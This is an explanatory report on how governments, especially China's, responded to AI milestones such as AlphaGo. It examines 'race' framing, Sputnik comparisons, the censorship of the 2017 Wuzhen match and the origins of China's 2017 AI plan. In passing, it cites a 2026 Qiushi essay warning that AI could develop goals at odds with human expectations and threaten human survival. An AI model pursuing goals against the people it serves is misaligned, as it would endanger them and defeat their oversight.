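# Government responses to AI milestones and the framing of AI as a race between the United States and China

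## What is an AI milestone, and what does it mean to call AI a race?

Governments have responded to advances in artificial intelligence (AI) with research money, national plans, trade restrictions and censorship. Fairly often, they have made no visible response. Most attention goes to the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. Many politicians, journalists and executives describe AI as a race that one of the two countries will win.

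An AI milestone is a publicly visible AI result that observers treat as proof that the technology has crossed a threshold. Talk of an AI race tends to increase after one. This happened in 2016 and 2017, when the computer program AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model. An advance that only specialists notice may matter more to the technology, but it is less likely to get a minister's attention.

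### Why board games made good milestones

Games make good AI milestones because the rules settle who won. Someone who has never heard of a neural network can understand a score of 4–1, and nobody disputes the human champion's standing. A result has more effect when it is a surprise, because if it arrives ten years before experts expected it, people start to wonder what else the experts have wrong.

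Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround the other's stones and control more territory. It began in China at least 2,500 years ago, and ancient Chinese scholars counted it among the four arts they had to master. The investor Kai-Fu Lee notes in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the basic rules fit into nine sentences, while the possible positions outnumber the atoms in the known universe. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by calculating enormous numbers of moves, but Go has far too many possible moves for that to work, so computers took longer to beat its best players. Go masters also said that the game required creativity and intuition, as Fortune's *Google AI DeepMind Wins Final Go Match* (2016) reported, and many people thought only humans had those qualities.

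AlphaGo was developed by DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. From 9 to 15 March 2016, it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, an 18-time world champion, for a prize of $1 million. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game, in which commentators called Lee's 78th move brilliant. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote that the milestone had come "a decade earlier than many predicted". Hassabis had a product to promote, but progress was fast. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), AI took about a year to go from being unable to win a match against the weakest professionals to no longer losing one to the strongest.

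The second match was in May 2017 in Wuzhen, a town near Shanghai, against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player ranked first in the world at Go. Ke lost the opening game on 23 May by half a point, the smallest possible margin, according to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017). Neither China's state broadcaster nor the video site Youku showed the game. Ke lost again on 25 May and resigned the third game on 27 May, losing the match 3–0. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

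AlphaGo's victory at Wuzhen probably surprised few people who followed Go. Over the winter, an anonymous online player called "Master" had won more than 50 games in a row against elite professionals, including three against Ke, before the world learned in January that Master was AlphaGo. The former champion Gu Li gave Ke a 10 percent chance of winning even one game. Most of the surprise had come earlier, in Seoul. The new element at Wuzhen was that a Chinese champion lost in China at a game the Chinese invented.

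Kai-Fu Lee thinks Deep Blue's chess victory proved little, since the program relied on custom hardware and guidance from chess champions, and threatened almost nobody's job. AlphaGo used deep learning, a method in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data. Other programs were already using it to recognise faces and speech and to decide on loans, which is a fair reason to take the Go result more seriously than the chess one. But mastering Go is far from showing that deep learning will decide which country leads the world, and governments that react to a milestone have to judge, knowingly or not, whether it will.

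### Sputnik, the comparison that officials keep using

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race* recounts that Americans could see an object crossing the evening sky and hear the satellite's beeps on the radio, and that many were frightened because a country that could launch a satellite could probably also hit the United States with a nuclear missile. Some writers described the reaction as hysteria, but *Response to Sputnik*, a historical chapter on the founding of NASA, calls it "concern and apprehension". Congress opened hearings that November. President Eisenhower asked for a civilian space agency in April 1958 and signed the law creating NASA on 29 July. The National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages,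 became law on 2 September, and NASA opened on 1 October.

A "Sputnik moment" has since come to mean a rival's technical feat that is said to shock a country into a national effort. The phrase suggests that the shock produces the programme, but the education act also had earlier origins. Its House sponsor, Carl Elliott of Alabama, already wanted federal scholarships when he went to Washington after the 1948 election, according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. The Senate had resisted federal aid to education for decades. After the launch, a Senate committee clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, and Elliott and Senator Lister Hill put "defense" in the name, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Sputnik plainly helped the bill to pass, but its sponsors would have wanted it anyway,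 which the dates alone don't show.

The alarm inside the government differed from the public's. According to the teaching site DocsTeach, when Eisenhower met defence officials and scientists a few days after the Sputnik launch, they worried about growing competition in high technology but did not think the Soviets had made a great scientific advance.

People have applied the Sputnik comparison to AI in both directions. Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment, though he conceded that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction of 1957. He noted that Beijing issued a national AI plan less than two months after Ke's defeat. In July 2026, Siskind (2026) reversed the roles in *China's Sputnik moment*, calling an AI model trained in China today's Sputnik. The second use is closer to the original in one respect. Sputnik was launched by the Soviet government, which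 the United States regarded as an enemy. AlphaGo's win over Ke lacked a hostile rival of that kind, since AlphaGo belonged to a private company and the Chinese Go Association and a provincial sports bureau co-sponsored the event.

### Four things people mean by a race

A frame is a way of describing a subject that emphasizes some of its features over others, usually with a hint about what should be done. Race framing describes AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a strong model that anyone may download. Someone using race framing would describe this as a Chinese gain and an American loss, while another person who agrees on all the facts might describe it as free software that American start-ups can build on.

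Once everyone assumes that AI is a race, there is little room to ask whether winning it would be good, as an essay from the London policy institute Chatham House observes. The essay also looks at indexes that rank countries by their "readiness" for AI, which serve as something like a scoreboard for the race. The index from the consultancy Oxford Insights used ten equally weighted indicators. Having an AI strategy counted as much as the share of the population using the internet, so a government could raise its ranking by publishing a strategy.

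"Race" also covers at least four different situations, and speakers slide between them.

The mildest meaning of "race" is economic competition. Firms and countries compete for customers, talent and income, nobody wins permanently, and both sides can get richer. For example, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) was writing about trade, though in an alarmed tone, when it described Chinese firms as "exporting those products around the world, squashing U.S. and global competitors".

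A technology race can also have a finish line, in which case whoever arrives second has lost. President Trump talked about AI this way on 13 September 2026 at a golf tournament in Ireland. The day before, the head of the AI company Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, and a reporter asked Trump whether it should. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins". The phrase doesn't specify what the winner would have reached. Go ends when the players count their territory, and the space race had the Moon as its goal, but there is no agreed finish line for AI in general.

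In an arms race, rival states each expand their military capability in response to the other. Two countries that buy drones for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race. A government in an arms race would typically say, "They are putting AI into their missile defences, so we must put it into ours."

Another race is to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public post saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Both companies are American, so this kind of race can happen without a foreign rival. People who see it as a race between countries believe that the first to build superintelligence, or even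 artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can), will gain a lead that nobody can close. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says American planners think the first country to AGI "will usher in the 100-year dynasty". The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* quotes Harithas and also reports signs that Beijing was betting on something different.

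One sentence can combine most of these. Axios warned that a "decisive" Chinese lead in AI would cost the United States its dominance in both the economy and military power. The sentence covers both trade and weapons, and the word "decisive" implies a finish line. A reader who accepts one part is likely to accept the rest.

Whether a chip sale to China is ordinary business or a serious mistake depends a good deal on which race one thinks the two countries are running. In December 2025 Trump announced that the government would license sales to China of the H200, an advanced AI chip made by Nvidia. This loosened American export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of chips, equipment, models or know-how to foreign buyers. Jake Sullivan, the previous administration's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump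 administration may be right to loosen* replied that Sullivan's position depended on superintelligence being close. If it was far off, the essay argued, strict controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The essay also claimed that AI progress had plateaued, which developments in 2026 have disproved, but its conditional argument still holds.

The last term is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened, and both end up less safe. The second state cannot tell why the first is building, so it prepares for the worst and builds too. The first takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and the two can end up in an arms race that neither wanted. Technology with more than one use makes the problem worse. In 1957, for example, a rocket that could carry a scientific satellite looked very much like one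 that could carry a warhead. In a 2025 strategy paper, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks applied similar reasoning to AI, warning that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, as summarised in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. An arms race can also start without such a misunderstanding, when one side wants to dominate the other.

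### How to read Chinese state media

Much of the evidence about Chinese reactions comes from newspapers, which work differently from American ones. In China, either the Communist Party or the state must own every media outlet, as Nieman Reports explains. The best known are the news agency Xinhua, the party newspaper People's Daily, and Global Times, a mass-market paper that People's Daily controls. The party's Central Propaganda Department manages their coverage through phone calls and written orders to editors. Radio Free Asia's *EXPLAINED* (2025) quotes the principle President Xi Jinping set out in a 2016 speech, that "what to report, what not to report, and how to report it" all involve taking a position. (The US government funds Radio Free Asia, but the speech was public.) A 2022 directive also made private internet platforms responsible for monitoring and deleting comments.

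The orders to editors are censorship directives, in which Chinese authorities tell media what they may not publish or broadcast, though many also tell editors what to run. They can be very frequent. Jimmy Cheng Qinghua, an editor at the state-run China Radio International, saw thousands of them on the station's internal network. He secretly collected more than 100 between April 2005 and August 2006, which the Committee to Protect Journalists reviewed for its *Falling Short* (2008).

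Outsiders usually learn of a directive through a leak, often one published by China Digital Times, a California-based website that translates such documents. Its editors warn that the wording may be inexact, because officials sometimes give the orders orally, and that the date may be that of the leak. Outsiders cannot fully authenticate a leaked directive, but they can compare it with what the papers then did. In an analysis of more than 300 directives that the Independent Chinese PEN Center republished, Freedom House found that leaked orders often match visible shifts in coverage. One common order is to use only Xinhua's copy on a sensitive subject. When a dozen outlets that normally write their own stories all post the same Xinhua text, they have probably received that order.

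Commentary is harder to interpret, because official outlets differ in how much authority they carry. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) ranks them, drawing on the former CIA analyst Alice Miller. Leaders' speeches and ministry statements rank highest, followed closely by People's Daily editorials, which represent the party's Central Committee. Lower down are pieces under pen names that pun on an office or a role. "Zhong Sheng", for example, sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre", and the paper's international department seems to write the column. Even specialists find the authority of these pieces hard to judge. Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment first called Zhong Sheng articles "quasi-authoritative" but later placed them at the upper end of the non-authoritative category. Some are also written for foreign readers. The Lowy Institute's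 *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* shows that the 2025 columns cited American experts and economic history to argue against American tariffs.

Global Times ranks even lower, and Miller holds that nothing in it is authoritative "in any meaningful sense". Western reporters still quote it constantly because it publishes quickly and its tone is belligerent. In late 2016, The Guardian relied on one Global Times editorial for a headline about Chinese state media urging plans to take Taiwan by force.

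The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss reads early, unofficial commentary as a sign of domestic pressure that the government has chosen to allow, and as a guide to "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China". If censors later delete an article, it went beyond those bounds. A commentary on AI in an official newspaper therefore shows, at a minimum, that the authorities allowed its publication. It takes a plan, a budget or a regulation to show that the government has decided to do what the commentary proposes.

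In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Yet the essay did not call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cautioned that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

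## How did China's government and state media react to AlphaGo?

The Chinese authorities allowed live coverage in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat a South Korean champion in Seoul. All the major online platforms in China streamed the match live, with narration and commentary, according to China Daily's *Matching wits* (2016). In May 2017, the authorities banned live coverage of AlphaGo's win over a Chinese champion in Wuzhen, although Chinese sports officials were co-hosting the match with Google.

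### How many people in China watched the Seoul match?

China Daily reported that before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, science graduates in China overwhelmingly backed the machine, while Go specialists backed Lee. Ke Jie, who would play AlphaGo a year later, gave live commentary on the games, according to Xinmin Weekly (2026). When Lee lost, Ke wrote on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, that AlphaGo could not beat him. Ke's following there grew from 18,000 to 420,000 in less than a week, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017).

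Later accounts have given larger figures for the Chinese audience. Google said that 100 million people watched the first game, 60 million of them in China, according to UIBE's *With Google's AlphaGo, AI gets closer to human intelligence* (2016), a digest from a Beijing university. After the match, Google wrote on its blog that "tens of millions" had watched live streams in China. It also counted 200 million page views for a Weibo hashtag about the match, but one person can account for many page views.

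A larger number appeared in April 2016 in *The Power Report*, a column in an American Go newsletter. Power (2016) wrote that Google estimated the "cumulative live audience for the five games" at 280 million, including YouTube as well as internet and television broadcasts across the Far East. This total presumably counts a person who watched all five games five times, so the average would be about 56 million per game, including Korean and Japanese viewers.

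Two years later, Kai-Fu Lee wrote that the games "drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers". The World of Chinese instead reported that all 280 million watched a single surprising move. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AlphaGo* gives a worldwide audience of over 200 million, which also conflicts with Lee's figure for China alone.

Sixty million is the better estimate of the Chinese audience, though it comes from the company that staged the match and seems to cover only the first game. China had about 730 million internet users at the end of 2016, according to the Associated Press report *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (Mcdonald, 2017), so roughly one in twelve watched. Kai-Fu Lee's figure would mean that more than one in three did. Sixty million is still an enormous audience for a board game, but Lee's larger figure makes the comparison with Sputnik look stronger than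 it is.

### What did Chinese newspapers say about AlphaGo?

Chinese newspapers mostly presented AlphaGo as a scientific advance, and several asked what China should learn from it. On 10 March 2016, the day after the first game, Science and Technology Daily (2016), the science ministry's newspaper, wrote that the leap in AI mattered more than the score. It also named Google as DeepMind's owner. By 16 March Lee had lost, and the newspaper wrote that this was not doomsday for Go, which had entered "a beautiful new world".

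Coverage on the news site ifeng was just as calm. Zhu (2016) reported that scientists thought it normal for robots to surpass people, since people have always built tools that do some things better than they can.

Other writers were more worried, but about machines in general rather than American ones. China Daily's *Are we prepared for the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2016) summarised a Beijing News comment that humans were the winners whatever the score but had to prepare for a future that AI might dominate. In the China Daily column *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat*, Zhang (2016) thought AI could not conquer the human race but might take over repetitive manual work. Zhang understood the workers' anxiety but saw it as "no reason for China to fall behind" in research.

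Chinese newspapers differed on how far behind China was in AI. On 13 March Jiang (2016) asked scholars about this for Wenhui Bao, a Shanghai daily. They answered that China had only just started, in both original research and applications, and urgently needed to catch up. Wei Hui, a professor at Fudan University, said the victory's significance depended on whether the method would work on other tasks. Six days later *Time to put AI knowledge to use* (Sun, 2016), another China Daily article, rejected the idea that Google was far ahead of Chinese companies and claimed that China hardly lagged in pure AI theory. Some of the difference may be because Wenhui Bao publishes in Chinese, while China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners.

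The Seoul games coincided with the annual sessions of China's parliament and its political advisory body. *喜见两会科普新气象* (2016), a Science and Technology Daily article whose title welcomes a new mood for popular science at those sessions, connected the two events. It predicted that machines like AlphaGo would start assisting lawyers and doctors, and described a surge of national pride on hearing Chinese scientists discuss the world's technological revolution. It argued that a people could call itself strong only if it had a place at the frontier of science.

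The interest revived in January 2017 with the news about "Master". Two days later, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2017) published an optimistic article in Xinhua's own newspaper about where China's AI was heading. An entrepreneur told them that the research gap with developed countries was closing, and they cited an existing government plan to create an AI market on the scale of 100 billion yuan by 2018. They also quoted Kai-Fu Lee, who saw Chinese advantages in talent, market size and local knowledge. Lee ran a fund that invested in Chinese technology companies, so he had a financial interest in this optimism, as he did later in the Sputnik comparison.

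These articles show that, before Wuzhen, Chinese editors could praise a Google program by name and print the view that China was behind. None of them was a People's Daily editorial, so they don't establish what the leadership thought.

### Wuzhen, day by day

Xinhua publicly announced the Wuzhen match in April 2017, according to a post on a Go forum, *Ke Jie to play AlphaGo in May* (2017). The venue was the hall where Chinese leaders hold their annual World Internet Conference. Chinese media gave the match considerable attention beforehand, according to *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again*, a report by the news agency AFP.

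A live-streaming company in Shanghai learned of the ban on Friday 19 May, four days before the first game. It had already sent staff to Wuzhen and had to call them back, one of its video editors told Quartz. Three Chinese journalists also told Quartz that the authorities had given them oral orders not to broadcast the event live. One said their publication had been ordered not to mention Google at all. Another was allowed to mention Google but not to write about its products.

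China Digital Times published a written version of the ban. International Business Times' *Why did China censor DeepMind AlphaGo's match against 19-year-old world Go champion* quotes its instruction that "no website, without exception, may carry a live stream", followed by an order to withdraw any stream already announced. The ban also covered text commentary, photography and "self-media", the Chinese term for individuals' accounts on social platforms. Push notifications were banned too, according to The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark*.

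Quartz could not identify who had issued the text. China Digital Times sometimes leaves out the issuing body to protect its source, as it did in its *Minitrue* (2017), so the site's editors may have known who it was. *Minitrue* also cautions that some leaked orders apply only to one region or one part of the media, which could be why the journalists described different rules about Google. The written text and the oral orders agree on the main point, a ban on live coverage.

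The first game began at 10:30 a.m. on Tuesday 23 May, in front of Chinese officials and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google streamed it on YouTube, which China blocks. Bilibili and several other Chinese sites copied each move live onto Go boards of their own, without any pictures from the hall. The boards seem to have breached a ban on live coverage "in any form", but fans were able to follow the game on them.

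Scores of reporters attended Ke's news conference afterwards. McDonald found that newspapers and websites reported his loss only briefly, and none of the reports mentioned Google. There was no television coverage.

English-language media were freer to name Google. In China Daily on Wednesday 24 May, Zhang (2017) named Google's DeepMind in *AlphaGo teaches to use AI to benefit humans* and, as the title suggests, drew a lesson about using AI well. Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, had named Google the day before. The orders about Google's name may have applied mainly to media with Chinese readers, or China Daily may have had special permission.

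Also on Wednesday, Google held an AI forum at Wuzhen with Chinese academics and businesspeople. According to Google (2017), its chairman, Schmidt, appeared there in conversation with Zhou Jiangong, the chief executive of the financial news group Yicai Media. Yet some Chinese journalists could not print Google's name that week. On Wednesday night, a recording of the first game was available on Youku, according to Macau Daily Times (2017).

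Ke came closest to winning on Thursday 25 May and said afterwards that he could feel his heart thumping. He resigned while most of the audience was at lunch. On Friday, five top Chinese players teamed up against AlphaGo and also lost. An English-language Chinese radio programme discussed the week's games and again named Google, according to the transcript in Tingroom's *新闻纵贯线 Today* (2017).

The third game, on Saturday 27 May, was one-sided. Nie Weiping, the hero of China's victories over Japan in the 1980s, came to commentate and said after an hour that AlphaGo had already won. Ke left the stage for nearly 20 minutes, and people in the audience whispered that he was weeping.

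Despite the ban, the match was well publicized in China. Fortune's *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017), a Reuters report, says that local news outlets and social media covered it widely, and that Ke posted about it to some 3.5 million Weibo followers. *Don't cry, Ke Jie* (Wu, 2017), an opinion column from Shenzhen, described the Chinese media as "abuzz" with reports. This is compatible with the Associated Press finding that individual reports were short. Newsweek's (2019) claim that Ke lost "with most of China watching" is harder to reconcile with the ban.

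Angry fans criticized the ban on Weibo. One could not understand "why a game held in China cannot be broadcast in China". Another wrote, "I just lost my chance to witness such a historic moment." A third asked whether politics had become so dangerous that the media could no longer cover something the public cared about.

Social media users were mostly kind to Ke, and many called him a hero. When Wang Sicong, a billionaire's son, mocked him for his earlier boasting, other users condemned Wang, and the post later disappeared from his account (The China Project, *Go master defeated by Google software, mocked by silver spoon boy*, 2017).

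### Was the ban about national humiliation or about Google?

The explanation that the government feared a heavy defeat for Ke would hurt national pride comes from a Guardian report, which The Irish Times reprinted. The report prefaced this with "it appears" and cited no official, journalist or document for it, so it is best read as a guess.

That guess is reasonable, given the game's history in China. In 1959 Chen Yi, the foreign minister and a keen Go player, said that Go rises and declines with the country. A Japanese delegation came the next year, and China won only two of 35 games. In 1961 a visiting Japanese woman, Ito Tomoe, beat a Chinese master so comfortably that she had time to leave the board and look at the flowers. The World of Chinese reports that people regarded this as a national humiliation.

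The authorities also manage news of other sporting defeats. In November 2017 China Digital Times published a directive about a Chinese table-tennis loss at the German Open. A ban on live coverage makes some sense if officials feared an embarrassing scene, perhaps Ke weeping backstage, because editors can't cut a live broadcast.

But an attempt to hide a humiliation would be hard to reconcile with what officials allowed. They let newspapers report the result within hours and let Youku show the game a day later. After the match, China Global Television Network, the state broadcaster's international channel, interviewed Ke, who said AlphaGo could see the whole universe while he saw only a small pond.

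The defeat was not much of a surprise, either. In April, *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭* (2017), an article in a Chinese scientific journal, had observed that the public seemed to favor the machine this time. Officials could have declined to co-host the match if they feared that even an expected defeat would embarrass the government.

Chinese masters had also lost to a computer before Wuzhen. In 2006 a machine from the Chinese company Inspur beat five grandmasters of Chinese chess 11–9, according to *人机对战再掀人工智能热议* (2016), an article in the same journal. The machine at Wuzhen, by contrast, was foreign and belonged to Google.

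Google had closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010, after tracing hacking attacks to China and refusing to keep censoring results. By 2017 it wanted to return. Chinese users had been able to use its Translate app since March, and it had announced plans to bring back its app store. Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017), another Reuters report, called the match "a major bridge-building exercise". Google's logos were clearly visible on the official stream, so a live broadcast would have shown them to millions of Chinese viewers for hours.

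The orders about Google's name fit this explanation much better. Someone worried only about Ke's defeat would have little reason to forbid a newspaper from mentioning Google, and even less reason to allow the company's name but not its products. The second order looks like an attempt to deny Google free advertising. The orders are also more direct evidence than the Guardian's inference, because journalists who received them described them, though anonymously and to only one news outlet. The brief Chinese reports omitted Google's name, which is consistent with the journalists' accounts.

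The quarrel with Google doesn't explain everything, though. It was already six years old in March 2016, when Chinese platforms streamed an event called the Google DeepMind Challenge Match and newspapers named the company freely. By the Wuzhen match, Google was on Chinese soil, with its chairman present and a business to promote, and the losing player was Chinese. These changes happened together, so comparing the two matches can't show how much each one mattered.

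The quarrel with Google is therefore the better-supported explanation for the ban, and worry about Ke's defeat may have contributed. The ban also came late, which suggests that different parts of the government wanted different things. The provincial sports bureau had been a co-host for weeks before the streaming company was told to bring its staff home. Perhaps an office responsible for propaganda or the internet overruled the sports officials, or someone senior noticed the event late.

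Even the Chinese hosts had mixed feelings about Google. Lin Jianchao, a vice-president of the Chinese Go Association, complained after the summit that Google could decide whether to play, and that it had chosen Go as an experiment and "not out of love for the game". Lin said Go was a career and a heritage for the Chinese.

Censorship orders are officially secret in China, and the reason for this one remains unknown. The State Council Information Office, which oversees the government's communications, did not reply when Quartz asked.

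## Did AlphaGo cause China's 2017 national AI plan?

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. AlphaGo probably didn't cause the plan, though many writers have since described it as the reason. Its win in Seoul, sixteen months before the plan, seems to have helped the plan's supporters win their argument. The Wuzhen match, where Ke Jie lost his last game to AlphaGo only 54 days before the plan was published, came too late to be the cause, because China's science minister had told reporters in March that the government was already drafting the plan.

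### Where the Sputnik story came from

The claim that AlphaGo prompted the plan has two main sources. Just after the plan came out, Mozur (2017) reported in The New York Times that two professors who had helped the government write it saw AlphaGo's victories as a kind of Sputnik moment for China. The article called AlphaGo one of the biggest boosts to the plan, which implies there were others. The professors were in a good position to know, but they were anonymous, so readers can't check which meetings they attended. They also probably worked on AI, in which case the plan promised money for their own field.

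The other source is Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book. Its Sputnik passage is mostly about Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where Lee's investment fund is based. Lee writes that the Seoul games "lit a fire under the Chinese technology community", and soon turns to the government's plan. This order suggests that the games led to the plan, but Lee doesn't quote an official or describe a decision in the passage. Lee also writes that Chinese venture investors responded to the plan by supplying 48 percent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. More than half of 2017 had passed before the plan appeared, so investors must have had other reasons for supplying much of that money.

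Later accounts repeated the professors' remark in firmer terms. Quartz wrote that the defeats "played a role" in Beijing's ambitions. According to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), the "Go debacle has led China to a Sputnik moment". In August, The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world’s first AI* (2017) described the games as "galvanizing" Chinese politicians to invest. The following March, Ding (2018) wrote in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* that AlphaGo had prompted officials to reconsider their AI strategy immediately. All four relied on the same New York Times article for this claim, so they don't add to the evidence.

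In 2020, the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* made the boldest version of the claim. In it, the political scientist Graham Allison and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt wrote that China's AI drive began with "President Xi Jinping's personal reaction" to the Go champion's defeat. In their account, Xi declared that China had to lead in AI and then set the targets for 2020 and 2025. They presented this as a summary of Lee's book, but Lee's Sputnik passage doesn't mention Xi, and their footnote supports only the targets. Schmidt had attended the Wuzhen match, but he wouldn't have learned Xi's reaction there.

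The best official evidence is a press briefing on 21 July 2017, the day after the plan's release (transcript in State Council Information Office, 2017). Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told reporters that Xi had issued written instructions on AI several times. Xi had written that AI would profoundly change human society and the world, and that China should move early to take the lead. The plan opens with almost the same words about changing society and the world, so Xi's instructions probably influenced it.

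Li gave no dates for the instructions, though, and he never mentioned AlphaGo, even when a Financial Times reporter asked what companies like Google and Amazon could contribute to China. He replied that the main lesson from the big foreign companies was how much they valued talented people. He also said that AI could outdo the human brain in some specialised areas, including games, but did not mention Go.

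Xi clearly took a personal interest in AI before the plan came out, but no public document shows that a Go match prompted it. Li's silence about AlphaGo is only weak evidence against a connection. The authorities had kept Google's name out of many Chinese newspapers in May, so a vice-minister was unlikely to credit a Google program for national policy in July.

Writers disagree about which match was China's "Sputnik moment". The Council on Foreign Relations and Ding date it to Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, while Newsweek dates it to Ke Jie's in 2017. Allison and Schmidt also chose 2016, but later in the same essay they say Lee lost in 2017. The date matters because a government can write a national plan in sixteen months, the time between Lee's defeat and the plan's release, but would struggle to do it in the 54 days after Ke's.

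### What was already under way

China had policies covering AI before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. In 2015 the State Council issued "Internet Plus", a policy that covered AI as part of spreading internet technology through the rest of the economy. By the spring of 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, was working with other departments on a three-year action plan for AI, as the journal *Science and Technology Review* reported at the time. They issued the plan that May, two months after AlphaGo's win. Its text presents it as a way of carrying out the 2015 policy. The plan set the goal of a 100-billion-yuan AI market by 2018, which Xinhua's newspaper cited after the "Master" games.

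Some projects that look like reactions to AlphaGo also had older origins. In early 2017 the planning ministry chose the search company Baidu to lead a national laboratory for deep learning. Quartz described it as "clearly modeled on DeepMind". But Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told Huanqiu (2017) that the laboratory was a response to "China Brain", a proposal he had made to the government in 2015.

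Work on the 2017 plan began in July 2016, when, according to Li Meng, a group of senior scientists including Xu Kuangdi proposed a major national AI programme. The leadership quickly agreed that China should have a national plan. On 1 September the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body of leading engineers, held the first meeting of an expert committee for what it called "AI 2.0". According to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), the science ministry had asked the academy for a strategy that would put China in the lead by 2030.

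In October 2016 the Obama White House published the first of three reports on AI. It drew attention in China, where Ding found a large jump in Baidu searches for AI that month, although the biggest jump of the year had come right after AlphaGo's victory in Seoul. One of the White House documents noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of journal articles mentioning deep learning, and Liu (2016), in *Tech savvies' views on China's AI 'fever'*, asked Chinese technologists what they thought of this. Some analysts later noticed similarities between the American reports and the Chinese plan. The reports may well have influenced the plan's content, but drafting had begun before they appeared.

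By February 2017 AI 2.0 had become one of the government's science "megaprojects", a status that brings substantial funding. The following month Li Keqiang became the first premier to mention AI in the annual government work report, according to the Wilson Center (2017). On 11 March the science minister, Wan Gang, announced that Beijing was drafting a national AI plan and would set up a special fund. He expected to release the plan soon after the parliamentary session ended on 15 March, according to *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (Meng, 2017). AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie at Wuzhen began ten weeks after Wan's announcement.

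The New York Times had also heard about the plan before its release. Mozur and Markoff (2017), in *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?*, described a coming national programme probably worth billions of dollars. Their article is dated 27 May, the day of Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. Two professors advising on the programme spoke to them anonymously because it wasn't yet public. They may well be the same two who later made the Sputnik comparison.

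The State Council dated the finished plan 8 July, only six weeks after the Wuzhen match. Several hundred experts had worked on the research and drafting, and both the State Council and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body, had to approve it. The match might have affected a few phrases or the timing of the plan's release, but it can't have caused a plan that the science minister had already announced in March.

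### Who wrote the plan, and why?

Vice-Premier Liu Yandong supervised the work. The science ministry, the planning ministry and the Academy of Engineering led the drafting, with help from universities and companies. Li Meng told the briefing that China wasn't trying to challenge any other country and that the plan reflected technological trends and China's own economic needs. The plan itself uses more competitive language. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) begins a section on China's situation with "AI has become a new focus of international competition." It then argues that other leading countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security, and that China had to do the same.

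The translators also published an analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), that offered several explanations for the plan. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese law and technology, saw it as a product of old planning habits. Chinese planners start from a central problem and then work out the smaller problems that follow from it. At the time, the central problem was that the economy's productivity lagged behind people's needs. Creemers thought the planners wanted AI mainly for domestic purposes, such as controlling healthcare costs in an ageing country and improving transport in big cities, and that military modernisation was only one aim among many.

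Paul Triolo and Graham Webster emphasized bureaucratic politics, describing the science ministry as "waning". They thought it was using AI to stay relevant, partly by linking AI to nearly every other science programme it ran. Ding also found signs of bureaucratic rivalry. Four agencies had shared responsibility for the 2016 action plan, but the 2017 plan assigned implementation to an office under the science ministry alone. By the time the office opened in November, fifteen ministries and departments were involved.

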